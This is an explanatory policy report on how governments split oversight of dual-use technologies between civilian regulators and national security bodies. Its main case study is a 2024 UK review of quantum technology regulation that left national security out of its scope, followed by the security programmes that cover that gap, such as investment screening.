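# Dual-use technologies and the split between civilian regulation and national security oversight

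## How governments divide responsibility for dual-use technologies

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and the encryption that protects a bank transfer can also protect an order to a submarine. Governments want the civilian benefits without giving an enemy the military ones, and most divide responsibility for these technologies between two kinds of body. Civilian regulators are public bodies that set or apply rules for safety, markets, privacy or similar aims. They deal with ordinary uses and mostly publish their reasoning. National security oversight is the work of defence, intelligence and security bodies, or ministers acting on their advice, who deal with the other uses and publish much less.

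Splitting oversight between civilian regulators and national security agencies protects people only if there is no gap between their responsibilities. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the security agencies work largely in secret.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The dual-use problem is much older than the term "dual-use". In his preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, ed., 2016), Robert Rosner traces it to imperial China, where the chemistry behind fireworks had produced "fire arrows" for battle by the tenth century. Rosner argues that the change since then is in the scale on which weapons can kill.

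Trade law uses the term in its military sense. The official summary of the EU rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. This covers a great deal of harmless trade, including everyday examples such as the software in self-driving cars, cited by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021). The American definition is wider. In *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, includes uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military ones. BIS adds that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover purely civilian items and some military ones that do not warrant the stricter controls on arms.

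In biology, the term also refers to research done for good ends that others could misuse to cause harm. A laboratory that studies how flu spreads between people to develop a better vaccine may learn things that would also help someone who wanted to cause an outbreak. Harris traces this usage to a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which focused on bioterrorism. A University of Maryland group that included Harris later widened it to cover accidents too.

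The two senses of "dual-use" lead to different kinds of rule. Governments can regulate a centrifuge by putting it on a list, because the military potential lies in the machine. The danger of an experiment depends more on who uses the result, and for what, so lists work poorly for research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that a White House policy of July 2026 replaced oversight built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach focused on the possible consequences of the research.

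### Why the work is divided

Governments divide responsibility for dual-use technologies partly for legal reasons. A regulator can do only what its statute allows, and one that oversees domestic product safety usually cannot stop a shipment at the border, block a takeover or demand an intelligence report. Those powers belong to ministers and security agencies.

Expertise divides along similar lines, though less neatly. Security agencies know what a foreign army is trying to buy, but they often know less than a company's engineers about what the product can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observed in *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) that critical technologies now come more often from the commercial sector, so officials need industry's help to decide what to control. The Commerce Department has a committee for this, whose members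 hold secret-level clearances and meet quarterly. Even so, CNAS found that classification, clearance requirements and cultural differences keep much of industry's knowledge from reaching officials. Officials also withhold the early notice of new controls that companies want, partly because they fear that companies will lobby against the controls or that adversaries will learn of them and stockpile.

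A civilian regulator typically consults, publishes its decision and has a duty to give reasons for it, and people who dislike the decision can often challenge it in court. This process works poorly when the decision rests on secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message. Officials can put the sensitive material in a classified annex to a public report, or leave the subject out altogether. A British review of quantum regulation left out national security partly so that the whole text could be public.

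The legal reason for dividing responsibility is the weakest, since a legislature can give a regulator new powers. The problem of secrecy is harder to solve with legislation, because even a regulator with full access to intelligence would have to choose between hiding the reasons for its decisions and exposing its sources.

### Four ways of dividing it

The simplest way to divide responsibility is a scope exclusion, a statement in a law, mandate or report that it does not deal with national security or military matters. The 1954 convention that founded CERN, the European physics laboratory, says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The EU AI Act also contains an exclusion. An exclusion is clear and easy to write, but it does not ensure that anyone else covers what it leaves out.

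Under a second method, a civilian body makes the decision but must, or may, consult security agencies first. For instance, an American company that wants to operate an imaging satellite applies to a civilian office, which asks defence and intelligence officials for their views on every application before it issues a licence. The public may see only the outcome.

Governments can also write separate rules for their own national security agencies. The US does this for computer security, with one set of standards for ordinary federal systems and another for the systems that the military and intelligence agencies depend on.

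Finally, some controls apply to an export, an investment or a piece of information, regardless of who regulates the product. A firm that builds quantum computers may have no specialist regulator at home but still need a licence to export one.

Most arrangements combine several of these approaches. Scope exclusions in particular depend on the others, because legislators who leave security out of a civilian law usually assume that parallel rules or export controls will cover it.

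Rearmament is also weakening the separation between civilian and military research in Europe, according to a 2026 SIPRI study of European research funding. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds only work "with an exclusive focus on civil applications", and most German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. But an EU regulation of December 2025 made an exception to the civil-only rule for one start-up fund, and the European Commission has proposed that the next Horizon programme, for 2028 to 2034, should support dual-use work. In March 2026, a court case in Bavaria ended with the conclusion that the state may prohibit civil clauses but may not force universities to cooperate with the military. European officials now also speak of research that is "dual-use by design", meaning that it is planned from the start for both civilian and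 military use. This adds a third meaning to the term "dual-use", and SIPRI points out that export controls do not automatically cover such research.

### The tools of national security oversight

Classification is the most direct tool. An authorised official decides that releasing certain information would damage national security and marks it as classified. The law then restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need to know it for their work. This also hinders the government itself, because experts without clearances cannot help with problems they are not allowed to see. In its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), the White House promises to "roll back over-classification that unnecessarily constrains participation".

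Before granting a security clearance, governments investigate a person's background, finances and foreign ties. American officials now want to vet research projects too. The White House science and technology strategy includes automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of the projects that win federal money, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

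Export controls prohibit sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a licence. When an exporter applies for one, officials weigh the item, the buyer and the likely use. A licence may be required because the item is on a published control list, or because of a particular buyer or use, which lets officials control unlisted items too. *The EU Research Security Initiative* (Héau, 2025) explains that the controls also cover knowledge and technical data shared by email or in a meeting. A university researcher can therefore break export law by sharing controlled knowledge in conversation without a licence.

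EU law exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as research without a specific practical aim. EU and national guidance refers to a nine-step scale of technological maturity to judge where basic research ends, and work on the bottom two steps is usually exempt. SIPRI doubts that the scale will be as useful for research that is dual-use by design, since even a project on the lowest step may already have an intended military application.

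A more basic weakness of export controls is that a buyer can try another country. According to CNAS, the US could restrain the nuclear plans of Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s because it dominated commercial nuclear energy, but when it restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for coordinating controls on dual-use goods, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could obstruct new controls aimed at its own war in Ukraine. The European Commission (2026) has begun an overall evaluation of the EU's dual-use regulation to look for shortcomings.

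Investment screening is the government review of purchases of companies or assets on national security grounds. A foreign buyer who cannot import a machine might instead buy the firm that makes it. Screening allows a state to intervene when an investment would give a foreign owner control of critical infrastructure or access to sensitive technology, and Héau stresses that this includes technology outside the export rules. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews deals and can demand safeguards as a condition of approval. The president can block a deal.

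The White House wants to close gaps in CFIUS's oversight. Its strategy includes plans to monitor some "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new site instead of buying an existing one, and to find more of the sensitive deals that the parties never reported. The US also restricts some American investment in foreign firms that work on AI, quantum systems, semiconductors, supercomputers or hypersonic weapons.

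### What counts as a national security system

Parallel rules need a boundary, and for American government computers Congress has drawn one. A national security system, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for federal information security, is an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of these tests:

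- its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic (code-making and code-breaking) activities related to national security;
- it involves the command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions;
- procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

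Congress exempted routine business systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, from the fifth test, so an ordinary army payroll system normally falls outside the definition. A classified network in a civilian department falls inside it, because the definition depends more on what a system does than on which department owns it.

The current rules for these systems date from June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The memorandum kept the statutory definition and replaced directives from 1990 and 2022. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-making, serves as "National Manager" for all such systems and can issue emergency directives to other agencies. A committee of defence, intelligence, budget and NSA officials writes the binding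 rules. Unless the committee decides otherwise, the public standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, apply as a minimum. Congress requires the White House budget director to keep the civilian standards complementary to the security ones as far as feasible.

On paper, this clearly connects civilian regulation and national security oversight. The line between them is presumably less clear in practice, since the White House also told the committee to set up a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies count as national security systems. Each agency must keep an inventory of its systems and make it available to the NSA director. An outsider can confirm that this duty exists, but would need other evidence to know how well agencies carry it out.

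### NSDD-189 and open research

The question of openness is most acute for scientific research, because research is meant to be published. US policy on this question dates from September 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

The Reagan administration worried about the Soviet bloc acquiring American technology. It also had a National Academy of Sciences study, led by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, which had found that much technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the flow. The White House (1985) presented the directive as a response to widespread concern that technology controls could stifle the free exchange of basic science.

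NSDD-189 applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. Fundamental research is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to control the results by classifying them. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards a grant, and must periodically review its grants for possible classification. Unclassified research stays free of restrictions on its conduct and reporting, except where a statute provides otherwise.

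The rule is appealing because it requires an agency either to classify a project, with the expense and lost talent that this brings, or to leave it alone. The agency cannot call the work open and then press the scientists to keep quiet. Scientists were pleased, and a *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone in a debate that had run since 1976. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The exception for statutes by itself leaves Congress plenty of room to restrict unclassified research.

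The policy has nonetheless lasted. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) reported that in May 2010 the senior Pentagon official Ashton Carter again told the armed services that they must not restrict the results of fundamental research unless it is classified. Universities still base their compliance rules on the policy. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) treats qualifying work as free of "deemed export" restrictions, which count sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US as an export. A project that accepts limits on publication loses this exemption.

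Recent pressure has come from conditions on whom scientists may work with. The 2025 defence authorisation act, as summarised by the Association of American Universities (AAU), bars Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, and the 2026 act extends the restrictions. The Department of War added further measures in January 2026, described in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*. Later that year, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. In October, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that universities were cutting such ties.

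The civilian side has followed. In July the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, described its existing safeguards as "not sufficient" and announced a ban on links between its grant-holders and restricted entities, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026). NSF has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals. McKenzie (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, that research organisations still warn the remaining limits could discourage collaborations that benefit the US.

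These restrictions don't classify any research results, and where Congress has legislated, they also fall within the directive's exception for statutes. But a scientist who can publish anything is still less free than the Reagan policy suggests if barred from working with a particular colleague. In this case, a civilian funder is enforcing a security aim under rules modelled on the Pentagon's.

### Four questions to ask of any division

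Any assessment of how well a division of responsibility works has to start with what the civilian body leaves out. The exact wording matters, because an exclusion for "military use" is narrower than one for "national security". The reason the body gives also matters, because a lack of legal power calls for a different remedy from a wish to publish in full.

The third question is which security programme is meant to cover the gap. A law or report sometimes names one, but otherwise the reader has to guess. The last question is what public evidence shows that the programme does cover it. Secrecy makes this the hardest question to answer, and a lack of published evidence does not prove that nobody is doing the work. Still, secret programmes can leave public traces, such as a refused licence, an auditor's report or a court judgment. A government that asks people to trust the arrangement can reasonably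 expect them to look for such evidence.

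## The British review of quantum regulation that left out national security

The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Regulating Quantum Technology Applications* (2024) is a public report on how Britain should regulate quantum technologies, which its armed forces and intelligence agencies also want. The council is a committee of independent experts that advises ministers on how to change regulation so that new technologies can reach the market quickly and safely. The government set it up after a 2019 white paper, sponsored by what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its earlier subjects included drones, fusion energy and AI in medical devices.

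The Office for Quantum, a unit within DSIT, commissioned the review through the National Quantum Strategy of 2023, which promised £2.5 billion for the field over ten years. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms and particles of light to do what ordinary devices cannot. Quantum sensors measure gravity, magnetic fields or time extremely precisely, and the council grouped them with quantum clocks and cameras. Quantum communication sends information in the states of single particles of light, mostly to share encryption keys. Quantum computers use quantum states to do certain calculations far faster than any ordinary computer.

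Quantum technologies have obvious military uses. A gravity sensor that finds an old mineshaft under a railway might also find a bunker, and a clock that keeps an airliner on course without satellites could do the same for a missile.

### Regulating uses instead of the technology

The council mainly advised regulating the uses of quantum technology rather than the technology itself. For example, a brain scanner built on quantum sensors would go to the medicines and medical devices regulator, which already knows how to judge scanners. The council argued that, over thirty years of experience with other new technologies, rules aimed at a whole technology had caused problems. A single quantum regulator would hold back some products, supervise others too loosely and soon fall out of date.

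The council also advised against early legislation. It argued that lawmakers should usually wait until a technology reaches step six or seven on the nine-step maturity scale also used in export control, when engineers have demonstrated the technology and people understand its risks better. Until then it preferred standards and guidance, which are easier to change. By early 2024 the leading sensors, clocks and communication devices had already reached or passed that stage. The council put quantum computers generally at steps four and five.

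Most of the 14 recommendations follow from this. The council wanted a forum where regulators could learn about quantum technology together, training for officials, test sites that involve regulators from the start, and more British influence over international standards. It also wanted government departments to become early customers. It did not ask for a quantum law or regulator.

### The scope statement

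The report excludes national security in two sentences of section 1.2. The council noted that some quantum technologies are dual-use by nature but put their national security implications out of scope. Its reasons were that covering them "will limit the ability for the report to be fully published" and that there were "existing work programmes already addressing some of the national security implications".

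The Office for Quantum's commission, as the council quoted it, was for a review of quantum "applications", with no exception for military ones. The exclusion of national security probably came in when the council chose its areas of focus, in consultation with DSIT's quantum policy team, the digital regulators and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The council did not record who proposed it.

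The council's wish to publish in full is reasonable, because it has to persuade regulators, companies and investors as well as ministers, and it can't do that with a report they aren't allowed to read. It had also warned that uncertainty about future rules was discouraging investment, and redactions would not have reduced that uncertainty. The council also doesn't control publication. Under the UK government's *The Regulatory Horizons Council Charter* (2026), ministers aim to publish its reports within three months of receiving them unless they give reasons for a delay, and secret material would be an obvious one.

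But this argument applies only to secrets, and much of the security side of quantum technology is public. The council took its definitions of quantum communication, computing, imaging, sensing and timing from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the British law on investment screening. It also discussed at length the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) published doubts about one form of quantum communication. A public chapter on security could have listed the responsible agencies, the laws they use and the questions nobody had yet taken up, without revealing any intelligence.

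The council lists Defence Intelligence, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the NCSC among those it consulted, all of whom could have helped with such a chapter. It did not publish what each told it, or whether any wanted security left out.

The council's appeal to existing programmes is weaker. It did not name the programmes, so readers could not look them up. It also said that they covered "some of" the national security implications, yet the review excluded all of them. On a plain reading, this left some implications that neither the review nor any programme known to the council was addressing, and the council did not say which.

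The two reasons are also hard to reconcile. If the programmes were public, the council could have described them and still published everything, but if they were secret, readers had to trust that they existed and worked.

### The strategy the review was meant to serve

The exclusion matters because the government had said that the council's recommendations would inform its approach to one goal of the National Quantum Strategy. The goal was a regulatory framework that supports innovation and ethical use and also "protects UK capabilities and national security". The council quoted this goal shortly after explaining that it would not deal with national security. Its review could therefore inform only part of the framework, and nobody published a companion review for the rest.

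Griffith (2024), then the science minister, welcomed the report in a letter to the council's chair on 28 February. He wrote that it aligned closely with the strategy, whose goals he linked to protecting national security, but he did not mention that the report had excluded national security.

The government's targets also combined civilian and defence uses, which the council had separated. One of the government's five quantum "missions" is for networks of mobile quantum sensors to be in use by 2030 in transport, telecoms, energy and defence. A regulator preparing for these sensors would presumably want to know whether the defence versions raise different problems.

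The council did notice one way the split could hurt civilian regulators. It warned that some quantum technology may pass from defence to civilian use and "bypass mainstream reporting", so that regulators are unprepared for it. It proposed that DSIT do more horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, and suggested four possible partners: the Government Office for Science, the National Quantum Computing Centre, the National Physical Laboratory and the proposed regulators' forum. It did not suggest the Ministry of Defence, which would be the most likely to know about technology coming out of defence.

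### Export controls

The report still discusses security, because companies kept raising it. Some quantum firms told the council that export controls were a barrier to sales abroad. They have to deal with British controls and often American ones too, including the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items. Start-ups find the rules daunting, and some of those consulted expected dual-use controls to be particularly hard to apply to quantum products.

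The council's approach to timing makes this problem more noticeable. It wanted civilian lawmakers to wait until about step six of the maturity scale, but export controls can apply from about step three under EU guidance. If Britain draws the line in a similar place, a quantum company may spend years subject to security controls, which the review left out, before any civilian regulator considers its product.

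The council wanted regulators to focus on how a technology is used and ignore the technology itself, whereas export control lists define items by their technical properties.

The council wrote that clear guidance and streamlined processes were "essential" for dual-use products, and noted that treaties make some export controls hard to change. But none of its 14 recommendations deals specifically with export controls. The government responded to each recommendation in turn, so its response doesn't deal with them either. This seems to me the clearest practical harm of leaving national security out of the review, because nobody had to respond to a problem that companies had reported and the council had agreed was real.

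### Quantum key distribution

The sharpest disagreement in the report is about quantum key distribution (QKD). Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages need a shared secret key, and QKD lets them create one by sending single particles of light, or photons. In the original scheme, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes each random bit in a photon using one of two settings, chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon using one of the same two settings, also chosen at random. They then compare settings over an open line, without revealing the bits, and keep only the bits for which their settings matched, about half of the total.

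An eavesdropper has to measure the photons without knowing the settings, and measuring with the wrong setting disturbs a photon. She will choose the wrong setting half the time, and when she does, the receiver has a 50% chance of getting a wrong bit. If she intercepts every photon, about a quarter of the bits the pair keep will be wrong. To detect her, they reveal and compare a sample. The chance that she causes no errors in a sample of *n* bits is (3/4)^*n*, which for 50 bits is less than one in a million. Real equipment also causes errors, so users set a threshold and discard the key if the error rate exceeds it.

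QKD is attractive because its security rests on physics, while most other methods rely on mathematical problems that a better computer might one day solve. But the security proof holds only if the lasers and detectors behave as the theory assumes. Over long distances, current systems pass keys through "trusted nodes", relay sites that someone has to keep secure. The two parties also need a separate way to prove who they are, or an attacker could pose as the receiver.

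The main alternative to QKD is post-quantum cryptography, which uses new mathematical methods that run on ordinary computers. But as the Regulatory Horizons Council pointed out, nobody has proved that these methods will withstand every future quantum attack. The two can also work together, since post-quantum methods can provide the identity checks that QKD lacks.

The NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, prefers post-quantum cryptography to QKD. The council quoted the NCSC's position that it did not endorse QKD "for any government or military applications" and that operators of business-critical networks should not rely on QKD alone. American agencies hold similar views.

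British law allows banks to buy QKD. BT and Toshiba have run a commercial network in London since 2022, with the accountancy firm EY and later HSBC as customers. But companies told the council that the NCSC's stance was discouraging wider use, and they wanted the agency to soften it. They pointed to Germany, whose information security office supports QKD projects while working on the security problems.

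The companies have products to sell, but even they accepted that quantum key distribution (QKD) needs a separate identity check. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) caution seems sensible for secret government messages. It is less clear how much a judgment made for government secrets should influence what a hospital or a bank buys. The NCSC is a security agency, yet it is in effect shaping a civilian market without a regulator's usual duty to consult. It did publish its reasons, so the council could discuss them in a public report.

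The council recommended that DSIT, the NCSC and industry keep reviewing the position together and develop ways to test QKD equipment, though it did not expect the NCSC to change its mind soon. The government accepted this, but in its response it described the NCSC as not supporting QKD for "classified government and military communications", which is narrower than "any government or military applications". The government did not explain the difference, which may reflect a softer policy or only looser drafting. The difference would matter to a company hoping to sell QKD to a local council.

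### The move to new encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's communications. An adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists, so the council urged early preparation for the move to post-quantum methods. This threat is a national security problem by any ordinary definition, but the council could not sensibly leave it out because it also affects every organisation that holds personal data.

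Cooperation between civilian regulators and the security side is easiest to see in the move to new encryption. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its paper *The Quantum Landscape in 2024* reports that staff from the financial, data protection and communications regulators attended a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) workshop on the move, and that the financial regulator surveyed firms on how well prepared they were. The DRCF expected this to be the main quantum topic for most of its members in the near term, and acknowledged that many quantum issues would fall outside their responsibilities.

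Companies also feared that the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful online content, would force providers to give access to encrypted messages, which would defeat the purpose of quantum communication. The government replied that the Act does not allow Ofcom, the communications regulator, to ban end-to-end encryption. But Ofcom can, as a last resort, require a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. This dispute, which has nothing to do with the armed forces, suggests that it would have been hard to write about secure communications while avoiding security altogether.

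### The government's response

Griffith had promised a response within three months. The UK government's response, *Regulating quantum technology applications* (2024), came out on 8 October, more than seven months after his letter and after a general election had brought in a new government. Ministers accepted 11 of the 14 recommendations in full and the other three in principle.

The three recommendations that the government partly accepted concerned test sites, government purchasing and support for bringing research to market. The government agreed to involve regulators in technical test programmes but left open whether to create regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It also declined to add new responsible-innovation conditions to its purchases of quantum technology at such an early stage.

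The government named ten expected members of the new forum: the four digital regulators, the regulators for civil aviation, shipping, medicines, energy markets and product safety, and the Intellectual Property Office. None is a defence or security body, and the list does not include the officials who handle export licences or investment screening.

The government gave the NCSC a role, mostly in encryption. The agency would help regulators and departments prepare for post-quantum cryptography, partly through the forum, and would keep talking to university researchers working on quantum communication. It would also remain in the Quantum Standards Network, a pilot scheme that coordinates British work on technical standards. The response assigned no security agency a comparable role for sensors, which may have the most immediate military uses.

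The government opened its response by repeating the strategy's aim of protecting national security. Like Griffith, it did not mention that the council had left the subject out.

### The forum and the council since 2024

DSIT launched the forum on 28 April 2025. The UK government's *Quantum Regulators’ Forum* (2025) sets out its terms of reference, which do not mention national security. Membership is voluntary, and the forum cannot give its members formal advice or direction. The founding members are the ten bodies named in the response. Working-level staff meet every quarter and directors once a year. DSIT was to chair the forum for its first 12 months and then, after a review, hand it over to the regulators.

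The forum is unusual internationally, but there is little public evidence yet of what it has achieved. In February 2026 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords that the council had produced the world's first approach to regulating quantum technology and that regulators were now meeting to discuss it, but that it was "very early days" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The NCSC has a more formal role in standards. In June 2026 the government announced a national version of the Quantum Standards Network, hosted by the National Physical Laboratory. The UK government's *Worlds first national network for quantum standards to boost UK leadership* (2026) lists the NCSC among the partners. Since the council wanted to rely on standards until legislation is justified, membership of the network may matter more than membership of the regulators' forum.

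The Regulatory Horizons Council became part of the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2025. The office is a unit of about 30 officials in DSIT that tries to remove regulatory barriers to new technology. David Willetts, a former science minister, chairs the office. The council still gives independent advice, but the government sets its work programme each year.

Willetts soon took an interest in the boundary between civilian regulation and national security oversight, which the quantum review had avoided. In *Pursuing military regulation could speed tech approvals, UK official says*, Hersey (2025) reported that Willetts said so much technology is now dual-use that companies might get approval faster for military use than for civilian use. Willetts hoped ministers would bear this in mind when they expanded his office's work.

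The UK government's *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators* named defence as one of two new priorities and noted that many of the technologies also have civilian uses. Willetts told the Lords in February 2026 that work on defence had only just begun (Industry and Regulators Committee, *Regulators and growth*, 2026). By July, when he gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, the office had narrowed that work to uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. He said that safety rules still require boats with nobody on board to have a fire-safe enclosed space, and that companies go to the Baltic states to test military systems because British rules make it hard to crash one drone into another.

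Willetts took no view on whether Britain should keep separate civil and military regulators, but he wanted to make it easier for companies to move between them. That would help with the frustrations he described. But his office exists to speed up innovation, so the change wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to check for gaps in security. If the military route really is faster, more companies may also start there, and civilian regulators would then see more products late, as the council had feared with quantum technology.

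### A classified annex or two versions

The council could have covered national security and still published a report. It could have added a classified annex for ministers and officials with clearance, or written a full classified report and published a version with the sensitive details removed. An American study of nuclear waste shows that the second option can work and how it can go wrong.

Spent fuel from a nuclear reactor stays hot and highly radioactive, and operators keep it for years in deep pools of water. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some scientists warned that terrorists who drained a pool could start a fire in the metal cladding around the fuel and spread radioactive material over a wide area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, defended the safety of the pools. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on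 science, for an independent assessment.

The Academies delivered a classified report in July 2004. Their committee concluded that an attack could, under some conditions, cause such a fire and release large amounts of radioactive material. It called for further analysis of individual plants and for precautions such as placing hotter fuel among cooler fuel and installing water sprays.

The Academies then prepared a public version. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2005 that a declassified text had existed since November, but that the NRC was withholding it because it considered some of the contents sensitive. Meanwhile the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, had sent Congress a public letter rebutting parts of the study, so people outside government could read the regulator's criticisms before the report itself. William Colglazier, the Academies' executive officer, objected that the letter was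 misleading and did not fully represent the committee's views.

The public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, appeared in April 2005, nine months after the classified one. The Academies stated that it contained all the findings and recommendations, some slightly reworded, and that they had removed details that might help terrorists. The public therefore got the substance, but an agency with a stake in the conclusions had influenced when people could read them and had used the delay to make its own case first.

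The committee also found that secrecy was hampering safety work. It recommended that the NRC share more of its analysis with plant operators and the makers of storage casks, who needed it to reduce the risks.

Producing two full versions of the quantum review would probably have been excessive. The American committee had to deal with secrets because its whole subject was a terrorist attack, while most of the British report concerns markets, standards and training. Council members and staff might have needed clearances, and security officials would have wanted to check every page of the public text. These steps could have further delayed the government's response, which was late even without them.

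A classified annex would have worked better in the British case. The council could have published its main report on time and said publicly which subjects the annex covered. Outsiders could not have judged the annex, but they can't judge unnamed work programmes either. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, might have been able to examine the annex.

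The easiest improvement would have been for the council to add a page listing the public programmes and the parts of the subject they did not cover, none of which required secrecy. The page would also have helped companies, since they would have known whom to ask about export licences or foreign investors.

### When secrecy is not the reason

None of these methods would help when a body excludes military matters for political reasons. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its mandate covers only the non-military domain.

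This limit reflects what states were willing to agree to, not a need for secrecy. The panel assesses existing research, and enough has been published on military AI for it to write a useful chapter without classified information. The General Assembly had already confined its March 2024 resolution on safe AI, which the US proposed, to non-military systems. Governments discuss military AI in other UN forums, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a few states can hold up an agreement.

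The British council could have covered security with the right clearances and a separate annex. The UN panel would need a new mandate from the General Assembly, and the states that wanted its current mandate limited would have little reason to vote to change it.

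## The British security programmes that cover quantum technology

The Regulatory Horizons Council wrote that existing programmes were dealing with some of the national security implications of quantum technology, but it did not say which programmes. The most likely candidates are investment screening, export controls, research security, and the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) work on replacing vulnerable encryption. Not all of this was in place when the council finished its review. Ministers made the first British export rules specifically for quantum computers on 7 March 2024, eight days after the science minister's letter welcoming the review, and the NCSC set a timetable for the new encryption a year later. The council may have known that both were coming.

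A hypothetical British start-up illustrates how the four programmes fit together. It builds a quantum computer with 120 qubits, the quantum equivalent of an ordinary computer's bits. It then sells 26% of its shares to a foreign investor, ships a machine to a customer abroad and hires a foreign doctoral student.

### Selling 26% of the shares

The share sale comes under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022. Ministers can use the Act to review a purchase in any part of the economy, but buyers must notify the government in advance only in 17 sensitive sectors, including quantum technology. According to the law firm CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*, the quantum sector covers quantum communication, connectivity, imaging, sensing, timing, navigation, computing and simulation, as well as quantum-resistant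 cryptography. A company is in the sector if it develops or produces any of these in the UK, and early design work counts as development. The definition excludes companies that only do fundamental research, only use other firms' quantum products or only supply components, though component makers may fall into another listed sector.

A buyer must notify the government when its stake passes 25%, and again at higher thresholds. The start-up's investor therefore has to wait for approval, as a British investor would. An investor buying 24% would not have to notify the government, but ministers could still call in the deal for review if the stake gave the investor real influence over the company's policy.

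The investor sends a form to the Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office. Once officials accept the form as complete, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. That assessment can take another 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, or by more if the buyer agrees. Days spent waiting for information that officials have requested do not count. A Cabinet Office minister then clears the deal, sets conditions or blocks it.

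The wait may matter more than the result for a start-up that is running out of money. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, it took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before, and 69 working days to get from call-in to final order. A full first review of 30 working days between those stages brings the total to 110 working days, or about five months.

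A notifiable deal is legally void if the buyer completes it without approval. The company can also face a fine of up to 5% of its group's worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. Ministers have so far made little use of these penalties. Officials found 42 potential offences in 2025–26 but, according to Baker McKenzie, imposed no penalties and instead asked for assurances about future compliance.

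### What the screening figures show

The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports 1,324 notifications in the same year, 16% more than the year before. Officials cleared 95.6% of the notifications they reviewed without further action. They called in 60 deals, and ministers made nine final orders. Eight orders set conditions and one blocked a deal.

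Six of the 60 deals had never been notified. Officials found them by monitoring the market, and three of the six ended in a final order, a far higher rate than among the notified deals. This is partly because officials presumably pursue an unreported deal only when they already have a reason to worry about it. Still, the three orders suggest that notification alone would miss some of the deals that matter. Nobody outside government can tell how many other unreported deals officials failed to find.

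CMS counted two final orders on quantum companies in late 2025, the first in the sector. In September the American company IonQ bought the quantum computer developer Oxford Ionics for $1.1 billion. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) requires the companies to keep current and future generations of the hardware in the UK, where the government can have it independently assessed. They must also keep the scientists, engineers and manufacturing capacity in the country.

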